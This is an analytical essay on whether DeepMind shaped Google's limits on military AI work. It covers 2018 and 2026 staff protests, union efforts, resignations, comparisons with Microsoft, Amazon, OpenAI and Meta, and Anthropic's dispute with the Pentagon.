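Winning recognition might not give the union much say over military contracts. The Central Arbitration Committee's guidance describes compulsory recognition as covering pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's managers similarly argue that employees cannot negotiate over which projects the company takes on. They seem to be right about what the law requires, although Google could agree to discuss more. A union might also make it easier to organise the "research strikes" that the CWU has proposed, in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini.

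In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, noted that this followed a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is weak evidence of Google's attitude.

### The resignations

Few people have publicly resigned over the contract. Turner left in June, and he knew of only one other person who had resigned for the same reason, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Mayrhofer wrote that management had "lost its moral compass".

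Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

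These numbers may understate the discontent. Liguori also made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the lab. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November that Google would ease the terms for new employees, and Steinhorn later wrote that the company was looking to amend existing contracts too.

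While the clause applies, anyone who leaves over a military contract has a good reason to keep quiet about it. If DeepMind's senior staff signed similar clauses, that would also help explain why so few of them have talked about the 2014 terms or the writing of the 2018 principles.

### The drone-swarm contest

Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review is the best evidence that the company still had working limits. Google withdrew two weeks before the petition to Dean, so the withdrawal cannot have been a response to it. The reviewers may have known that employees would object, but they apparently did not need a public campaign to act.

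Google may have given up this contest and then signed the April contract partly because the harm from drone swarms was easier for its reviewers to assess. A reviewer can easily imagine what an army would do with drone swarms, but "any lawful government purpose" doesn't specify a use to judge. Turner made a similar point when he asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms that it had no means of knowing.

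The other likely reason is that, by late April, refusing the classified contract would have meant joining Anthropic in a public dispute with the government. By contrast, a company can leave a contest quietly, and the Pentagon will still have other entrants.

On either explanation, Google's reviews can still stop a project built for an obviously military purpose, but they offer much less protection when an army buys a general-purpose model and decides later how to use it.

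### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 by early June | More than 600 when Google signed, about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | About a dozen | Three people named publicly |
| Labour market | Strong demand for AI researchers | Layoffs across the industry, but DeepMind's researchers still scarce |
| Management's response | Long staff meetings, then a promise not to renew | No announcement, and a memo defending military work |
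| Result | Google left Maven and published principles | Google kept the contract |

According to TechSpot, more than 4,500 Google workers demanded protection from layoffs in July 2026, roughly as many as had signed the Maven letter. Staff could evidently still organise a large petition even though Google had closed internal mailing lists after 2018, so difficulty organising does not fully explain why the April letter drew fewer signatures. The Maven letter circulated for months, while the April letter had much less time before Google signed the contract, and many employees had not heard of the deal. The two petitions of 2026 also suggest that many workers were more worried about their jobs than about the deal.

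Current and former employees said that they had lost influence since 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, blamed this on cost-cutting and managers' hopes that AI could replace engineers. The DeepMind organisers who spoke to Steinhorn were more confident, saying that the lab's researchers were hard to replace and that it had not laid anyone off in years. Both accounts could be right if influence has shifted from Google's engineers in general to the smaller group who build Gemini.

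That group may not have used its strongest threat. Turner inferred from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. The inference is fairly weak, since Dean could have made the threat and Pichai could have ignored it. Dean's later departure does not show whether he had threatened to resign.

Managers have also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, according to Transformer. Joining a protest in 2026 therefore carried a greater risk of being fired than signing the Maven letter had.

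The price of giving in has risen too. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff influence had never been very direct, and worked by making a project too costly to continue. If *C* is the cost that protesters can impose on Google, *V* the value of the contract and *G* the harm the government would do in return for a refusal, managers have a financial reason to give in when

*C > V + G*.

Leaving Maven angered Pentagon officials, but the department still gave Google a share of its cloud contract in 2022, so *G* turned out to be modest. After the treatment of Anthropic, Google had reason to expect *G* to be much larger. Even a protest as big as the one in 2018 might therefore have failed in 2026.

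### DeepMind or staff across Google?

Google as a whole deserves more credit for the internal reviews than DeepMind does. Google set them up to apply the 2018 principles across the company, and the staff protest was probably the main reason those principles included a ban on weapons. DeepMind staff may have taken part in the drone-swarm review, but Bloomberg's report, as Turner quoted it, does not identify the reviewers. If a senior person at the lab insisted on leaving the contest, DeepMind would deserve considerably more credit.

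The Pentagon's distrust of Google also stems mainly from the 2018 protest, in which DeepMind's staff were one group among several. The 18 people from the lab who signed the court brief added to that distrust. The two subjects of the "should not be used for" clause match the limits that Anthropic had refused to give up. Google's lawyers probably took them from that dispute, and there is no sign that they came from DeepMind's 2014 terms.

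DeepMind's own pledge on autonomous weapons has no expiry date. Turner argued that signatories who stayed were breaking it, because they were building AI for a military that wanted autonomous weapons and had accepted no binding limits. He thought they should explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer held to it, or leave. A signatory could answer that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. One DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. This is only a partial defence, because a model in a data centre could still choose the drone's targets.

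DeepMind's employees, rather than its leaders, supplied much of the resistance in 2026, including the petition to Dean and the union campaign. The organisers in London asked Google to restore its 2018 commitments, even though the 2014 terms were reportedly stricter about military use. They had a practical reason, because the 2014 agreement has never been public, whereas anyone can read the 2018 list and hold Google to its wording.

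## What Google might have done without DeepMind

Google was avoiding military work before it owned DeepMind. When it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in December 2013, its executives said Google would honour the firm's existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself, according to a news report quoted by eWeek.

Microsoft and Amazon, which did not own DeepMind, provide a second check on what Google might have done without it. Employees at both companies protested at about the same time, but neither company banned weapons work.

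### Google's robots and the Pentagon

The contracts Google inherited included a $10.8 million deal to supply robots for a contest, according to ITPro's *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was holding the contest to develop robots that could help in disasters.

Google also owned one of the contestants, Schaft, a Tokyo company it had bought in late 2013. Schaft scored highest in the trials that December and qualified for another $1 million from DARPA. A month later, Popular Science's *Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge* cited a source who said that Google did not want more military funds. On 21 March 2014, DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* announced that Schaft would fund itself, which freed money for other teams. By late June, Schaft had left the contest to work on a commercial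 product, according to eTeknix's *Google Robot Pulled out of Military Service, Aims to Develop Consumer Model*.

Google's robotics team still felt the same way a year later. Roll Call's *Google Snubs Pentagon Robotics Contest* (2015) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the team had no interest in military applications or Pentagon funding and was cutting its defence projects as far as it could.

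In this respect Google was stricter in 2014 than under its 2018 principles, which expressly allowed it to help armed forces with search and rescue. Its motive may have been commercial, and it would have had that motive without DeepMind. An analyst quoted in CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* thought that Google's motto "don't be evil" was mostly public relations, but that Google knew its income depended on users' trust.

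Only the December statement clearly came before the DeepMind purchase, and Hassabis had been negotiating with Google for much of 2013. His conditions could in theory have influenced what Google said about robots, although Google probably disliked military work before he set them.

Still, turning down a $1 million grant is a much smaller commitment than publishing a ban. Google's reluctance was informal, cost it little, and did not stop Google Cloud from taking on Project Maven in 2017. This history makes it more likely that Google would have given in to a protest against military work, but it doesn't show that Google would have adopted a written rule without a protest.

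### Microsoft and Amazon in 2018

In June 2018 Amazon employees sent a letter asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop selling face recognition software to the police. They also wanted Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, a data company that worked for the US immigration authorities. About 450 people signed the letter. Bezos did not agree, and in October he told a conference that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon suspended police use of the software only in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd set off protests across the United States.

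Microsoft's employees came closer to repeating the protest at Google. In October 2018 an anonymous open letter asked Microsoft not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had just stopped pursuing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied in a blog post that the company would keep supplying the American military, and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work.

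The following February, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a roughly $480 million contract for army headsets, stop developing weapons technology and publish a policy committing to that. Google's employees had asked for almost the same things. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not withhold technology from democratic institutions, and Microsoft kept the contract.

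Google's pledge therefore set it apart from both rivals, as *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* pointed out. This comparison gives some support to the view that DeepMind mattered, since Google, which owned the lab, was the only one of the three companies that banned weapons work.

But Google differed from the others in several ways that had nothing to do with DeepMind:

- **Size of the protest.** More than 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, while the headset letter began with a few dozen names. Amazon's employees were also objecting to police and immigration work, so a weapons pledge would not have answered them.
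- **Defence revenue.** Microsoft had sold to the Pentagon for decades, and Amazon already ran a cloud service for the CIA and was the favourite to win JEDI. Google had little military business to lose.
- **Company culture.** Google had encouraged its employees to argue with managers, which helped the organisers.

Two companies are also too few to show much. Suppose that any large technology company facing such a protest had a 70% chance of adopting a weapons pledge. Both Microsoft and Amazon would then fail to adopt one with probability

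*0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09*.

That is unlikely but quite possible. At 50%, the figure is 0.25. Their refusals are therefore some evidence that Google would not have made the pledge without DeepMind, but a good explanation of Google's own circumstances could easily outweigh them.

### The loosening of 2024

Other AI companies had also restricted military use, and most relaxed their rules before Google did. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, though it still told customers not to use its models to develop weapons. It later partnered with Anduril, a defence contractor. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, although its terms barred other users from military work. The same month, according to Olson, Anthropic joined with Palantir to sell its Claude models to defence contractors.

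*Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* described all three companies as removing their restrictions on military and defence uses. This overstates Anthropic's change, because Anthropic kept two limits that became important in 2026.

None of these companies owned DeepMind, so even without the lab Google would probably have faced similar pressure to relax its rules. Army interest in language models was growing, and each company that relaxed its rules made it easier for the next to do the same. Google dropped its list about 13 months after OpenAI changed its policy. DeepMind may have caused that delay, if Google would otherwise have followed OpenAI immediately. But Google had another reason to wait, since deleting a famous pledge attracts far more attention than editing a usage policy.

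### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic is the main exception to this trend, although it never refused military work in general. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

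These limits were much narrower than Google's 2018 list. Transformer even named Anthropic among the contractors that took up Project Maven after Google left. The limits were also hard to enforce because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

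On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

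Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic later gave a court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

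Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" such concerns. If Google was one of them, DeepMind's leaders had not persuaded the company even to raise autonomous weapons with the Pentagon. But Hegseth was bargaining and had good reason to make Anthropic look isolated.

### Where the dispute stands

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and courts have so far reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon could still use other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal.

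An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, two to one. The majority thought weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, a request still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

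Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. Yet Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that officials were still working out how to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats, even as they defended the designation.

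Congress may restrict such designations. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in July contained language that would stop the government from using the label against an American company for declining contract terms. This would make it less risky for Google to refuse terms.

### Does Anthropic's governance explain its refusal?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of its board. Both arrangements make it easier to turn down a profitable contract, because shareholders have less power to punish the directors.

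But they allow a refusal without requiring one. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit controls it, yet it accepted the Pentagon's terms. Pressure from outside shareholders doesn't easily explain Google's decision either, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and other investors could not have forced the company to sign.

Amodei's own commitment probably explains more. He exchanged emails and draft contract wording with the Pentagon for three months, and in January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Giving in a few weeks later would have embarrassed him in front of employees who had joined a company known for its concern with safety. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

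Anthropic took a larger risk relative to its size by refusing than Google would have taken by refusing the same terms. Anthropic was much smaller, and Amodei refused after Hegseth had told him about the supply chain threat. This counts against the argument that Anthropic refused because it had less to lose than Google, which sells far more to the government.

The clearest difference from DeepMind is authority, since Amodei ran his company while Hassabis ran one unit of Google and reported to Pichai. Hassabis might not have refused the contract even if the decision had been his. He had called some work for governments a moral duty, and an independent DeepMind might have behaved like OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

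### Six companies compared

"Safety-minded lab" here means a group founded largely out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic count because each began that way as a whole company.

| Company | Safety-minded lab inside | Staff protest | Weapons pledge or similar limit | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | DeepMind, from 2014 | More than 4,000 signatures in 2018 | Public ban on weapons work, 2018 | Until February 2025 |
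| Microsoft | No | Smaller protests in 2018 and 2019 | None | n/a |
| Amazon | No | About 450 signatures in 2018, over police and immigration work | None | n/a |
| OpenAI | The company itself | None comparable before it changed its policy | Ban on military use by customers | Until January 2024, though a ban on developing weapons remained |
| Meta | No | None comparable | Ban on military use of Llama | Exception for US defence users from November 2024 |
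| Anthropic | The company itself | None comparable | Contract limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, but the Pentagon stopped buying |

All three companies with a safety-minded lab adopted some limit, and only one of the other three did. That looks like a pattern, but four companies in the table had limits, and there are 15 ways to pick four companies out of six. Three of those ways include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the pattern would appear by chance

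*3/15 = 20%*

of the time. The limits also differ in kind. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic restricted their customers, whereas Google's ban covered what Google itself designed or deployed.

Having a safety-minded lab does not seem to have made a company's limits last. Google and OpenAI both loosened theirs, and Anthropic's decision may reflect its leaders in 2026 more than such labs in general. Government pressure was also much stronger by 2026, and nobody knows whether Google would have kept its promise to leave Maven if it had faced the kind of threat that Anthropic did.

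The table cannot separate DeepMind's effect from that of a very large protest, because Google is the only company that had both. A better comparison would be a company with 4,000 protesters and no such lab, or one with a lab like DeepMind and no protest over military work. No large technology company fits either description well.

Google's own circumstances are therefore a better guide to the baseline than Microsoft's or Amazon's. Google had a huge protest, little military revenue, a long-standing dislike of Pentagon work, and an ethical charter that it says it began in 2017. These suggest that *p₀*, the chance that Google would have banned weapons work by the end of 2018 without DeepMind, was perhaps 0.8. On that estimate, Google's purchase of DeepMind accounts for the remaining 0.2. *p₀* should be lower if the lab's employees were essential to the protest, and higher if the 2017 draft already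 included a weapons ban for reasons unrelated to DeepMind.

Without DeepMind, Google would probably still have dropped the ban at about the same time. By February 2025, OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their own rules, and a new administration was hostile to limits on AI. Google might have acted a year earlier or later, but it dropped the ban even with Hassabis running its main AI unit, so it seems unlikely that it would have kept the ban without DeepMind.
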